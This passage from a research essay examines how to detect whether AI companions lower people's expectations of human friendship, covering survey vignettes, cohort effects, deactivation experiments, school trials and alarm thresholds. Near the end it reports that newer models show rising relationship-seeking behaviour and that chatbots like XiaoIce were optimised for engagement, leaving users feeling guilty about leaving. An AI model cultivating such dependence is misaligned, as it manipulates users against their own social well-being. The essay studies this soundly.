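The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone imagines the described person as having the same amount of connection. This seems the riskier of the two assumptions for questions about friendship. An older reader may picture someone who sees two friends a month and spends the other evenings without talking to anyone, while a younger reader pictures someone who messages those friends all day. The younger cohort's rating of 4 would then reflect a fuller imagined life, and its standard might not be lower. A better description would say how often the person calls and messages friends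 and whether she talks to an AI, but people tend to read long descriptions less carefully.

In *Satisfaction with Social Contacts of Older Europeans*, Bonsang and van Soest (2011) used vignettes to study how satisfied 6,999 people aged 50 and over in 11 countries were with their social contacts. On their own scales, 85% of Dutch respondents were satisfied or very satisfied, the third-highest share. When the researchers estimated how the Dutch would have answered on the scale Germans used, the figure fell to 69%, the lowest of all.

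That correction may be partly mistaken. One vignette described Mary, who quarrels with her husband and spends little time with him, though they both have many friends. About 45% of the Dutch thought she would be satisfied or very satisfied with her social contacts, compared with 8% of Swedes. The Dutch may use the word "satisfied" more freely, or they may think that good friends make up for a bad marriage, but the method attributes the whole difference to how people use the word.

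Within countries, the correction barely changed which groups came out as more satisfied or the estimated effect of age. This suggests that Europeans in their fifties and their seventies used the scale in much the same way. Teenagers with AI companions might still use it differently.

Direct tests of the assumptions have been discouraging. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011) rejected both for older English people's reports of physical and mental functioning, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. Researchers should therefore check vignette results against time diaries, as King and colleagues checked theirs against an eye chart. If the diaries also showed that the younger cohort saw fewer people, the vignette result would be much more believable.

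Researchers can add vignettes to existing surveys without making them much longer. King and colleagues usually used five to seven, but found that two or three well-chosen ones gave much of the benefit. Researchers can also give the vignettes to a random part of the sample and apply those answers to the rest.

Vignettes correct for recalibration, but not for a change in what people think a friend is. To detect that change, researchers could ask what a friend ought to do. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys that asked Americans how much different relationships should involve care, exchange of favors, authority or sex. The answers predicted people's moral judgments about behavior in those relationships better than the two people's closeness or degree of kinship did. If researchers repeated such a survey every few years, they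 could see whether people had stopped expecting care from friends, or had begun to expect it from an AI.

### Age, period and cohort

Suppose all these methods worked and showed that young people have lower standards than older people. This could be an age effect, if people want more company as they get older, or a cohort effect, if people born later formed a lower standard and will keep it. There could also be a period effect, which changes everyone's standard at the same time. Researchers can't fully separate the three with data alone, because a person's age and the year of the survey determine their year of birth.

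The invented figures below are the number of evenings a month with friends that people say would be enough.

| Age | Survey in 2026 | Survey in 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 |
| 60 | 8 | 6 |

One explanation is that each cohort keeps its standard for life and later cohorts start lower. People born in 2006 want four evenings at 20 and still want four at 40. Another is that people in every cohort want two more evenings for every 20 years they age, while the whole society comes to want two fewer every 20 years. These changes cancel out, so someone born in 2006 still wants four evenings at 40.

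Both explanations fit every number in the table, and more surveys following the same pattern wouldn't help tell them apart. In general, researchers can add any amount k to the effect of each year of age and of each later birth year, and subtract k from the effect of each later survey year, without changing the predictions. The changes cancel because k × (age − survey year + birth year) is always zero.

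The difference matters for lock-in. If the drift across society stopped in 2046, then under the second explanation, but not the first, people who were 20 that year would come to want more company as they aged.

Data can reveal sudden breaks, because the problem affects only steady trends. If people born after 2015 had much lower standards than those born just before, and the gap appeared at the same birth year in every survey, a smooth effect of age or period couldn't explain it. But AI companions spread over several years and to people of all ages, so there may be no sharp break. Without one, researchers have to assume something, such as that people want about as much company at 50 as at 40, and say openly that the result depends on it.

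Claims about "the AI generation" should be modest. If a survey finds that 18-year-olds want less company than their parents do, the reason could be their age. Comparing 18-year-olds in 2036 with 18-year-olds in 2016 removes that explanation, but everyone else's standard may have fallen too, so researchers should make the same comparison for 50-year-olds. If only the young had changed, that would suggest a generational difference, though they might just have reacted more strongly to changes that affected everyone. Even a real generational difference might not come from AI, since many of the same people spent part of their childhood in pandemic lockdowns.

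### The illusion of decline

Researchers could miss a real loss if people's standards have fallen, but they could also infer a loss that never happened if people remember the past as better than it was.

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) examines 177 survey questions, asked between 1949 and 2019, about whether Americans had become less moral. On 84% of the questions, a majority of respondents reported a decline. People were about as likely to report one at the start of the period as at the end. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

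The researchers then looked at 107 questions about how people were behaving at the time, such as whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. More than four million Americans answered these questions between 1965 and 2020. Their answers hardly changed, with the year of the survey explaining less than 0.3% of the variation on average. Cooperation in a standard economic game rose between 1956 and 2017.

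People also tended to think the decline began during their own lifetimes. In one study, participants rated on a seven-point scale how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times. The average rating was 4.27 for 2021, 4.96 for the year participants turned 20, 5.13 for the year they were born, and 5.14 for 20 years before that, so they saw almost no decline before they were born.

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones. Together, these would make the present look bad and the past look good even if nothing had changed. If so, the illusion should be weaker for people we know. Consistent with this, participants thought that people in general had become less kind and honest between 2005 and 2020, but that the people they knew had improved.

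The same bias could easily affect memories of friendship. If most 70-year-olds say that neighbors used to drop in and friends used to have time for each other, that is not evidence that they did, so older people's memories can't be the baseline for judging AI companions. People can also make the opposite mistake. In the research on nature, some forgot a decline that had happened.

The evidence that morality held steady also has weaknesses. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that people in Los Angeles might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, although there was far more of it in 2022. They reply that most of their questions were about specific acts, and that the meaning of "stranger" or "line" is unlikely to have changed. This is a good answer for questions about letting someone go ahead in line, but it is less convincing for questions about being treated with respect,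 because people who had come to expect less respect could give the same answer as before.

Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* objects that most of the questions about current behavior covered only about 2000 to 2015. It adds that the share of Americans who consider others trustworthy fell from about 45% to 30% over roughly 50 years, yet the survey year explained only 0.8% of the variation in answers. A simple calculation for a steady fall of that size gives the same figure, because people's answers differ so much within any one year. A 15-point fall in the share of people with a close friend would also look negligible by this measure, so researchers should report the change in percentage points.

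The essay also suggests another reason people date the decline from their birth. People may judge the present by the morals they learned as children, so they see a decline whenever those morals go out of fashion. If the same is true of friendship, older people are right that something has changed, but the young may be doing well by a different standard.

Researchers can check reports that friendship has declined by asking people when the decline began. If 70-year-olds and 30-year-olds each say it began around the time they were born, chatbots can't explain their answers. If both groups say it began around 2023, AI is a more plausible explanation, although news coverage of AI could lead people to give the same answer.

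Asking older people about their present standards avoids the problem of memory. They can rate the person who sees two friends a month, for example, without having to remember anything.

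## Finding out whether AI is the cause

If AI users have less human contact than other people, AI may have reduced it, lonely people may have turned to AI, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may have led to both. Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by surveying the same people over time, taking AI away from randomly chosen users, or changing how many people in a school or town use it.

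| Design | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys of the same people | Which changes tend to come first in ordinary life | Anything unmeasured that affects both AI use and loneliness |
| Deactivation experiment | What happens over some weeks to people who give up AI | Slow changes, and whatever AI does to everyone at once |
| Trial on whole schools or towns | Effects that pass from one person to another, including shared norms | Changes across a whole country |

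### Following the same people

A single survey can't show which of two related things causes the other. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, and their well-being was about half a standard deviation lower than that of other users. The gap was wider among people who confided more in the chatbots, but unhappy people may have more to confide. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being.

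The same study is weaker evidence about isolated people than Stanford HAI's summary suggests. People with fewer close contacts were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they tended to have lower well-being. But Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that companionship use strengthened or weakened the link between a small network and low well-being.

Repeated surveys can at least show what comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that at each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life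 decisions as well as seeking company.

In its simplest form, this kind of analysis predicts loneliness at one survey from loneliness and chatbot use at the previous one: L₂ = a + bL₁ + cU₁, where L is loneliness and U is chatbot use. If c is positive, among people who were equally lonely at the earlier survey, those who used chatbots more were lonelier at the later one. A second equation predicts later chatbot use from the same two earlier answers.

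Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. However, they measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Dunn says this is because people's broader sense of connection is stable, so chatbots would change it only slightly.

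Another possible explanation is that a single question measures isolation imprecisely. Suppose that chatbots have no effect and people's true loneliness stays the same. Suppose also that 40% of the variation in their answers is noise, and that chatbot use has a correlation of 0.3 with true loneliness. The simple equation would still put c at about 0.1 standard deviations, because chatbot use would be correlated with some of the loneliness that the question had missed. Researchers can reduce the problem by using longer questionnaires or by comparing people with their own average over several surveys.

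Other events between surveys may also explain the link between chatbot use and social connection. Folk and Dunn asked about moves, breakups, new relationships and new children. Breakups tended to come before a drop in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the link, but illness or job loss still might. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

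*Living with AI Companions*, which surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, has a more basic limitation because it asked only in the second survey how much time people spent with others in person. At that point, heavier users spent less time with people and had lower well-being. But without an earlier measurement, the study can't show that anyone's time with people had fallen.

Heavier use in the first survey also did not directly predict lower well-being in the second. The researchers did find an indirect link, in which heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used chatbots heavily at the second survey were less happy. But the second finding compares answers that people gave at the same time, so unhappiness could have caused the heavy use.

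The paper's abstract attributes the link between chatbot use and well-being mainly to lower in-person contact, but its estimates suggest that such contact accounts for between a quarter and a third of the link. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation heavier spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, which corresponded to well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. In-person time did not explain the remaining link of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant but is not necessarily zero.

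Only 439 of the 1,182 participants took the second survey. Most of the others had left the recruitment website, so they hadn't necessarily lost interest. But heavier users and happier people were less likely to return, so part of the drop in average life satisfaction, from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, must reflect who came back. The researchers corrected their main analyses for dropout, but no correction can fully account for differences they didn't measure.

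### Taking AI away

A deactivation experiment avoids most of these problems because researchers choose at random who gives up the technology. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages from other devices.

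The table shows how the two-week group changed relative to the one-day group, in standard deviations. The intervals are rough calculations from the paper's estimates and significance tests.

| Outcome | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
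| Social support | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Daily time spent socializing | 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.27 |

The effect on loneliness was small. The average person in the two-week group became less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. The difference in time spent socializing was uncertain on average, but it grew significantly over the two weeks. There was no significant effect on mood, general well-being, or hours worked.

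Most participants weren't using AI for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. AI may therefore have taken the place of asking other people for help. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. Asking for this kind of help may also lead to more personal conversation, such as family news.

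This explanation is plausible, but the participants' own accounts give it limited support. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of those who had given up AI for two weeks explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI. A slightly larger share mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and 42% reported little or no change. Part of the effect may come from less screen time, in which case giving up some other website might have helped too.

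The experiment also doesn't show what would happen to people who rely on AI for company. Repeating it with them would show whether they feel lonelier without AI, as Bloom's argument suggests, but it would require more care, because many of them would mind losing access. In the first Character.AI survey, people agreed on average that they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available (5 out of 7).

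Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, which could have affected their answers. Someone who believes that AI isolates people might expect to feel less lonely without it, and so report feeling less lonely. The comparison group was asked to give up AI for a day to limit this bias. A large trial of Facebook and Instagram used a similar design. According to Northeastern Global News, its comparison group left the platform for one week and the others for six. The lack of any effect on mood is also somewhat reassuring, since people who expected a break to do them good would probably have reported feeling better in general. But they might have expected only their social lives to improve, and every measure of social contact was self-reported.

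The participants were also paid volunteers who were all willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably excluded the people most attached to it. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. This may be why 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the main study but only 74% of the one-day group did.

That difference could create a false effect if the people who left the one-day group were doing unusually well. The extra dropouts made up about 12% of that group. By a rough calculation, they could account for the whole difference in loneliness only if their own loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed. This seems unlikely, though a smaller gap could explain part of the result. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to allow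 for dropout.

The experiment needs repeating with more people. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the effect they found on loneliness during the break was a third of that. They also changed their preregistered main analysis, although the original kind of analysis gave similar results. About a fifth of those who finished the two-week condition used AI at least once when they weren't supposed to, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

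People who had given up AI for two weeks were still less lonely two weeks after the break, but it isn't clear why. They said they were still using AI less than the others were, although records of their ChatGPT use didn't clearly confirm this. Their loneliness may have stayed lower because they had kept up with people they had started seeing, or because they had never fully gone back to AI.

An average effect also combines uses of AI that may have opposite effects. The Association for Psychological Science article describes another experiment by Dunn's group, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. Taking away AI would remove this benefit along with any harm.

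### Why trials on individuals can miss a change in norms

In all of these studies, AI users and the people they are compared with live in the same society. If AI companions change that society, the change affects both groups, and comparing them won't show it.

Suppose that using an AI companion means a person spends one fewer evening a month with friends. Suppose also that when everyone in a community uses one, each person loses another three evenings a month, because friends call less and the local choir has closed. A trial that randomly assigns a few residents to stop would find a loss of only one evening, because the residents who stop and those who continue are equally affected by other people's use. Going from no users to all users would reduce everyone's evenings with friends by four a month.

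The same trial would also find that non-users were doing better than users, which is true but misleading. Non-users have one more evening a month than users, but three fewer than they would have if nobody used an AI companion.

Trials may be especially likely to miss AI's effect on standards of connection. A 15-year-old learns how often friends normally meet largely from what her classmates do. If she gives up her AI companion for two weeks, her classmates will carry on as before, and her idea of normal will probably stay the same. So a trial could find no difference between users' and non-users' standards even if AI had halved the standards of both groups.

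The effect on other people could also be good. If people took their minor complaints to a chatbot, their friends might find them better company and see them more often. In the formula, g would then be negative, and a trial on individuals would make AI look worse than it is.

Researchers could look for these effects cheaply by also surveying the friends of people in a deactivation experiment. If the friends saw more of the participants but less of everyone else, contact would only have shifted from other people to the participants. If the friends' total contact rose, a study of the participants alone would underestimate the benefit. The surveys would still not reveal a change in norms across a community, because most of its members would be using AI as before.

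### When users would prefer that nobody had it

Research on social media shows how different the answers can be when researchers ask about a whole community. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, either alone or along with others. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers could later draw a price at random and carry out the deal if a student's answers implied accepting it.

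| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, while the researchers also offer to pay other participating students to stop | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok or Instagram user wanted money to quit alone but would have paid for everyone to quit together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use something because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. Users in this position most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. Among people who didn't use the platforms, 83% would have paid something to remove TikTok from their campus and 56% to remove Instagram. This is fairly direct evidence that a technology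 can make people who don't use it worse off.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), the researchers truthfully told students that a platform would be closed down for their whole campus if two thirds of the students at their university signed up. Students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram, although the offer might have seemed far-fetched. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence. Students given the same offers for map apps wanted to keep them, so the result doesn't seem to come from how the offers were worded.

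The result for TikTok is less clear than the averages suggest. Among TikTok users, 60% gave answers about money that implied they would be better off if everyone left, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The participants were all college students, and missing a social event may matter more in college than later in life.

A similar trap is less obvious for AI companions. Someone who leaves Instagram may not hear about a party, but someone without an AI companion misses no such news, because other people's chats with theirs are private. A trap could still form if friends became harder to reach. A student might start talking to an AI in the evenings because her friends were talking to theirs, and they might all prefer that everyone stopped.

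Researchers could make students the same offers for AI companions. If each student wanted money to stop using them alone, but would pay for the whole school to stop, the students would be in a trap. But people in a trap know they would prefer things to be different. Students whose standards had fallen along with their human contact might want money in both cases, as they would if AI companions did no harm. This method therefore can't detect a loss that people have stopped noticing, only one that they regret but can't escape alone.

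Most of the Instagram users in the 2023 experiment said they would prefer a world without the platform. Students who were 20 at the time had been about seven when Instagram appeared in 2010, so they could have had little experience of teenage life without it. This result bears on generational amnesia, since growing up with a technology evidently doesn't always make people accept it as normal.

Taking a technology away from everyone can also change what people do instead. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that the value people placed on other social apps rose more when TikTok disappeared for everyone than when they gave it up alone. Someone who gives up an AI companion may turn to a friend, who is a better alternative if she isn't busy with her own AI.

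### A trial in schools

To measure effects that pass between people, researchers have to vary how many people in a community use AI. Schools are practical for this because teenagers' friends often attend the same school and researchers can recruit many schools at once.

A trial in Bradford, England, offers a model. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026) describes a plan to randomly assign 30 to 36 year groups in 10 to 12 secondary schools, with about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. In half of the year groups, a phone app limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it at night for six weeks. In the other half, the app only records use. Each year group shares the same rules so that the researchers can measure effects across groups of friends, according to Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children's mental health*.

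According to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, the trial's main outcome is anxiety, but the researchers will also measure time with friends and family; they aim to finish their analysis by midsummer 2027. The grant is £1.2 million over two years, according to Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial*, so an ordinary research funder could pay for a trial of this size.

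The Bradford design would need two changes to study AI companions and norms. Six weeks is too short for pupils' idea of a normal friendship to change, so the trial should last at least a school year. Researchers should also assign whole schools rather than year groups, because pupils in different years mix in clubs and corridors, and some are siblings.

Suppose 60 schools took part and researchers surveyed 100 pupils in each. In 30 schools, chosen at random, nothing would change. In the other 30, researchers would restrict AI companionship for a random three quarters of the pupils but not the rest. That would allow three comparisons. The last column shows, for each, the difference in standard deviations that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting.

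| Comparison | What it measures | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted and unrestricted pupils in the same school | The effect of a pupil's own AI use | 0.12 |
| Unrestricted pupils in schools with restrictions and pupils in unchanged schools | The effect of schoolmates' AI use | 0.17 |
| Restricted pupils and pupils in unchanged schools | Both effects together | 0.15 |

These figures assume that 3% of the variation in pupils' answers comes from differences between schools. If schools differ more than that, the trial would need more schools, because 100 pupils at one school would provide less information than 100 pupils at different schools. A trial on individuals can't provide the middle row. If unrestricted pupils also saw more of their friends, or came to expect more of friendship, the change would have to come from the people around them.

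The restriction would be difficult to design. An app can block services sold for companionship, but it can't easily tell whether a pupil opening ChatGPT wants help with algebra or with a break-up. Researchers could block general assistants for restricted pupils and give them one that helps with schoolwork but doesn't act as a friend. The experiment would then miss the kind of displacement that Zhao and colleagues may have found, since pupils could still ask the AI for help they might have sought from a classmate. Some pupils would also borrow a friend's phone, which would make the measured effects smaller.

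Some pupils may confide in an AI because they have nobody else. In a trial of AI companions, the school would have to give these pupils an adult to talk to from the first day and let them withdraw without explaining why. The Bradford researchers left WhatsApp unrestricted because families rely on it, and a trial of AI companions should likewise leave pupils free to message people.

Researchers should record how much contact pupils have and how much they think is enough, before the restrictions begin and at the end of the year. They should also collect evidence that doesn't depend on pupils' own accounts, such as attendance at clubs and whether two pupils name each other as friends. A study this long needs the unchanged schools for comparison, because people's contact was already changing before chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science article reports research in which the number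 of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019. Without the comparison, a continuing decline could hide a benefit from the restrictions.

Even if the trial found no effect, AI companions could still have done harm. Clubs that closed may not reopen within a year, and pupils who never got used to calling on each other may not start. Taking a technology away can have different effects from introducing it, and the Notel researchers were able to study an introduction. A school system that planned to give every pupil an AI assistant could come closer to their study by choosing at random which schools got it first. The schools still waiting would serve as a comparison group, but only for the effects of that assistant, since many pupils would already be using others at home.

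## Deciding when to raise the alarm

A trial in schools would take years to plan, run and analyze. Waiting for the result would do little harm if people could easily go back to expecting more of each other, but a great deal if their lower expectations had become hard to reverse by then. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Even If AI Can Cure Loneliness* warns that products that replicate human connection may be changing social norms "in ways that can't be reversed". That is possible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect.

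### What could make a lower standard hard to reverse

Of the possible causes of lock-in, the closing of meeting places has the best evidence, from the studies of television in Notel and Indonesia. But those studies don't show how hard it would be to restart a club if people wanted it back.

People could also find that fewer of their friends are free. Suppose a woman has five friends, and each has a 40% chance of being free on a given evening. The chance that at least one can meet her is 92%. If AI companions kept more of her friends at home and halved each one's chance of being free to 20%, her chance of seeing anyone would fall to 67%. Another halving would reduce it to 41%. At some point she might stop asking, and then her friends would have one fewer person to call. The research on TikTok and Instagram supports the general idea that people can feel stuck with a technology because others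 use it, but for AI companions this is still conjecture.

Companies that earn more when people talk to an AI for longer have a reason to make it hard to leave. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives and engagement targets among the possible causes of harm, and note that the developers of the chatbot XiaoIce explicitly optimized it for engagement. They also describe Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it. But they present the links from incentives to harm as hypotheses for others to test. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* suggests what the result can look like, since some of its participants said the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit.

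There is better evidence that the products are changing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues analyzed 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones showed more relationship-seeking behavior toward users. This doesn't show that companies intended the change, and they don't always defend heavy use. For example, OpenAI supported a California law that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

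It could also become normal to see asking a friend for help as a burden, because the friend might wonder why an AI wouldn't do. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reviews evidence for an earlier step. In a study done with OpenAI, people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day. After 28 days, their preference for seeking support from humans had fallen by 10.3%, and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. The review argues that each good experience with an AI makes people more likely to choose one next time. But preferences that shift this easily may also be easy to reverse, and people can prefer an AI without thinking that asking a friend is a burden.

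The most speculative cause is that people lose social skills through lack of practice. This is plausible, especially for children, but the participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said their AI partners had taught them new social skills. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

The deactivation experiment gives some reason to doubt that adults have reached lock-in. ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants saw people more often within two weeks. However, they had learned to be a friend before chatbots existed, and they still had friends to call.

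### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent," he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

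A baseline shift would make the dilemma worse. Collingridge assumed that a technology's consequences would eventually become apparent, as they do when a chemical poisons a river. After a baseline shift, the people living with the consequences might never notice them.

In another respect, AI companions are an easier case than the dilemma suggests, because a company can change software much faster than a country can rebuild its roads. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors when it already had a large teenage following. Reviving the habits and clubs that people had let go would be slower.

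*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) argues that the dilemma rests on doubtful assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and that Collingridge also criticized it. Researchers are learning about AI companions gradually, for instance, and trials of three or four weeks have already found some effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares Collingridge's version of the dilemma with one by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that puts more weight on uncertainty. Writing about overexploited resources such as fish stocks, the three advised governments to act before scientists reached a consensus.

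Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge for the dilemma and neglect his remedies. One was to keep options open, so that a society doesn't come to depend on a single technology. Another was to prefer many small units to a few very large ones, because small mistakes are easier to correct. For human contact, keeping options open could mean a town paying to keep a half-empty youth club open for a few more years. The town would waste a modest amount of money if the worry turned out to be wrong, but if it was right, this might be much cheaper than starting again.

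### How long detection would take

Suppose that people's standard of connection falls by 0.01 standard deviations a year. After 25 years the total would be 0.25, and the average person would expect about as much as someone at the 40th percentile did at the start. Researchers question a new random sample every year and fit a straight line through the yearly averages. They use the usual two-sided test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing is changing, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real decline (80% power). The number of annual surveys they need is the smallest T for which

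T(T² − 1)/12 ≥ (2.8/d)² × (1/n + v²)

Here d is the drift per year, n is the number of respondents per year, and v is the typical size of a random shock that moves everyone's answers in a single year. The left side grows as the surveys cover a longer period. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% test and 0.84 for the 80% power.

With 2,000 respondents and no shocks, the right side is about 39. The left side is 28 with seven surveys and 42 with eight, so researchers need eight. The other figures come from the same formula.

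| Respondents per year | Surveys needed without shocks | Surveys needed with shocks of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in one place | 8 | 11 |
| 10,000 in one place | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 in each of ten places | 5 | 6 |

An election could cause a shock, as may have happened in the confidants dispute, and so could a change of survey company. A shock of 0.03 standard deviations is small, about the same as the sampling error in a survey of 1,100 people. Yet it removes most of the benefit of a larger sample, because it affects everyone questioned that year. Even if researchers questioned the entire population, they would need ten surveys.

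Spreading the same 10,000 respondents over ten places helps much more, because shocks specific to each place partly cancel out. Adding places doesn't help with a shock that hits all of them at once, such as a pandemic.

Starting early matters just as much. Eleven annual surveys that began in 2027 would end in 2037, when the standard would have fallen by 0.10 standard deviations. If researchers began in 2032, they would finish in 2042 and have no record of the first five years of decline. A more lenient test would do little to make up for a late start, because accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm would only reduce the number of surveys needed from eleven to ten.

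The formula somewhat understates how many surveys researchers would need, because it treats the size of the shocks as known when they would have to estimate it from the same few surveys. It also makes the optimistic assumption that the drift is steady. A faster drift of 0.02 a year would take seven surveys of 2,000 people to detect instead of eleven.

### Early warning signals

Ecologists have looked for signs that a system is about to change. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, describes how a lake, a climate or a fishery can recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point, beyond which it moves quickly into a different state. Each measurement therefore resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation, and the measurements fluctuate more widely.

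In a simple model, a share φ of each deviation from normal carries over to the next measurement, and the variance of the series is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²). As φ rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the variance grows nearly fivefold. A researcher could in principle see this increase before the tipping point, without knowing its cause.

The woman who stops asking her friends out suggests how friendship could reach a tipping point, but social data rarely meet the requirements for using the same signals to detect one. The system has to be approaching a tipping point slowly, and a standard that slides a little each year, like the fish stocks in Pauly's argument, may never reach one. The disturbances also have to stay about the same size, or a more eventful decade will look like a warning.

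The series also has to be long. By a rough calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in autocorrelation from 0.3 to 0.6, researchers would need about 135 measurements before the rise and 135 after it. That would take 270 years with annual surveys. Weekly surveys would take about five years, but if people's standards recover over years rather than weeks, most of the extra measurements would add little information.

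Measuring recovery directly may still be useful. Researchers could record how quickly people go back to seeing friends after a disruption such as a flood or the closing of a popular café. If recovery took longer in towns where many people confided in AI, and hadn't taken longer there before they began to, that would be a reason to investigate further, though not a forecast.

### An alarm that someone has to answer

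Since no method gives much advance notice, a practical alarm has to rely on slow surveys and on decisions made beforehand. Researchers should fix the measures, the comparison year and the thresholds before they see any results. Otherwise people will argue about whether each disappointing figure counts. Researchers should also keep the first years of the series as a permanent baseline.

The first threshold could be fairly low. With 2,000 respondents a year and random yearly shocks of 0.03 standard deviations, a fall of at least 0.06 standard deviations between two three-year averages would occur by chance about once in 40 comparisons. Checking every year would increase the chance of a false alarm, so researchers should set a higher threshold or limit the number of checks.

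Every announcement should report both the level of contact and the standard people expect. If only contact has fallen, the usual remedies for loneliness apply. If both have fallen, the next step is to check health and other outcomes that don't depend on standards. If only the standard has fallen, people may be about to see less of each other, or they may be interpreting the question differently.

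A named body then has to respond. For example, a national statistics office could publish the figures, and the health ministry could have six months to reply publicly, even if only to say it would do nothing. Without such a duty, governments can easily leave a slow decline to their successors, since no single year's figure is alarming.

The strength of evidence needed to justify a response depends on the losses from a missed harm and from a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, M the loss from missing it and F the loss from responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, so p must exceed F/(F + M). If a miss would be four times as bad as a false alarm, a probability above 20% is enough. If the response would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold rises to 33%.

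This is a reason to set more than one threshold. Crossing the first might only commit a government to paying for a trial or a larger survey, which costs little. Restricting AI companions for adults should require much more, including evidence that AI is the cause.

False alarms do harm people. A widower could lose the conversations that get him through the evening, and people who hear that friendship is collapsing might conclude that nobody wants to see them. Another false alarm like the one about confidants could also lead people to dismiss a correct warning later. But the people harmed by a false alarm will object, so the mistake is at least likely to be noticed. If people had stopped expecting more of each other, few would complain that no one had warned them.

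### What current laws and surveys collect

California has the most detailed rules on companion chatbots in the United States. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer them to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. The reports must state how often the companies referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and may contain nothing else. They could help prevent deaths, but they would not show how much users see their friends.

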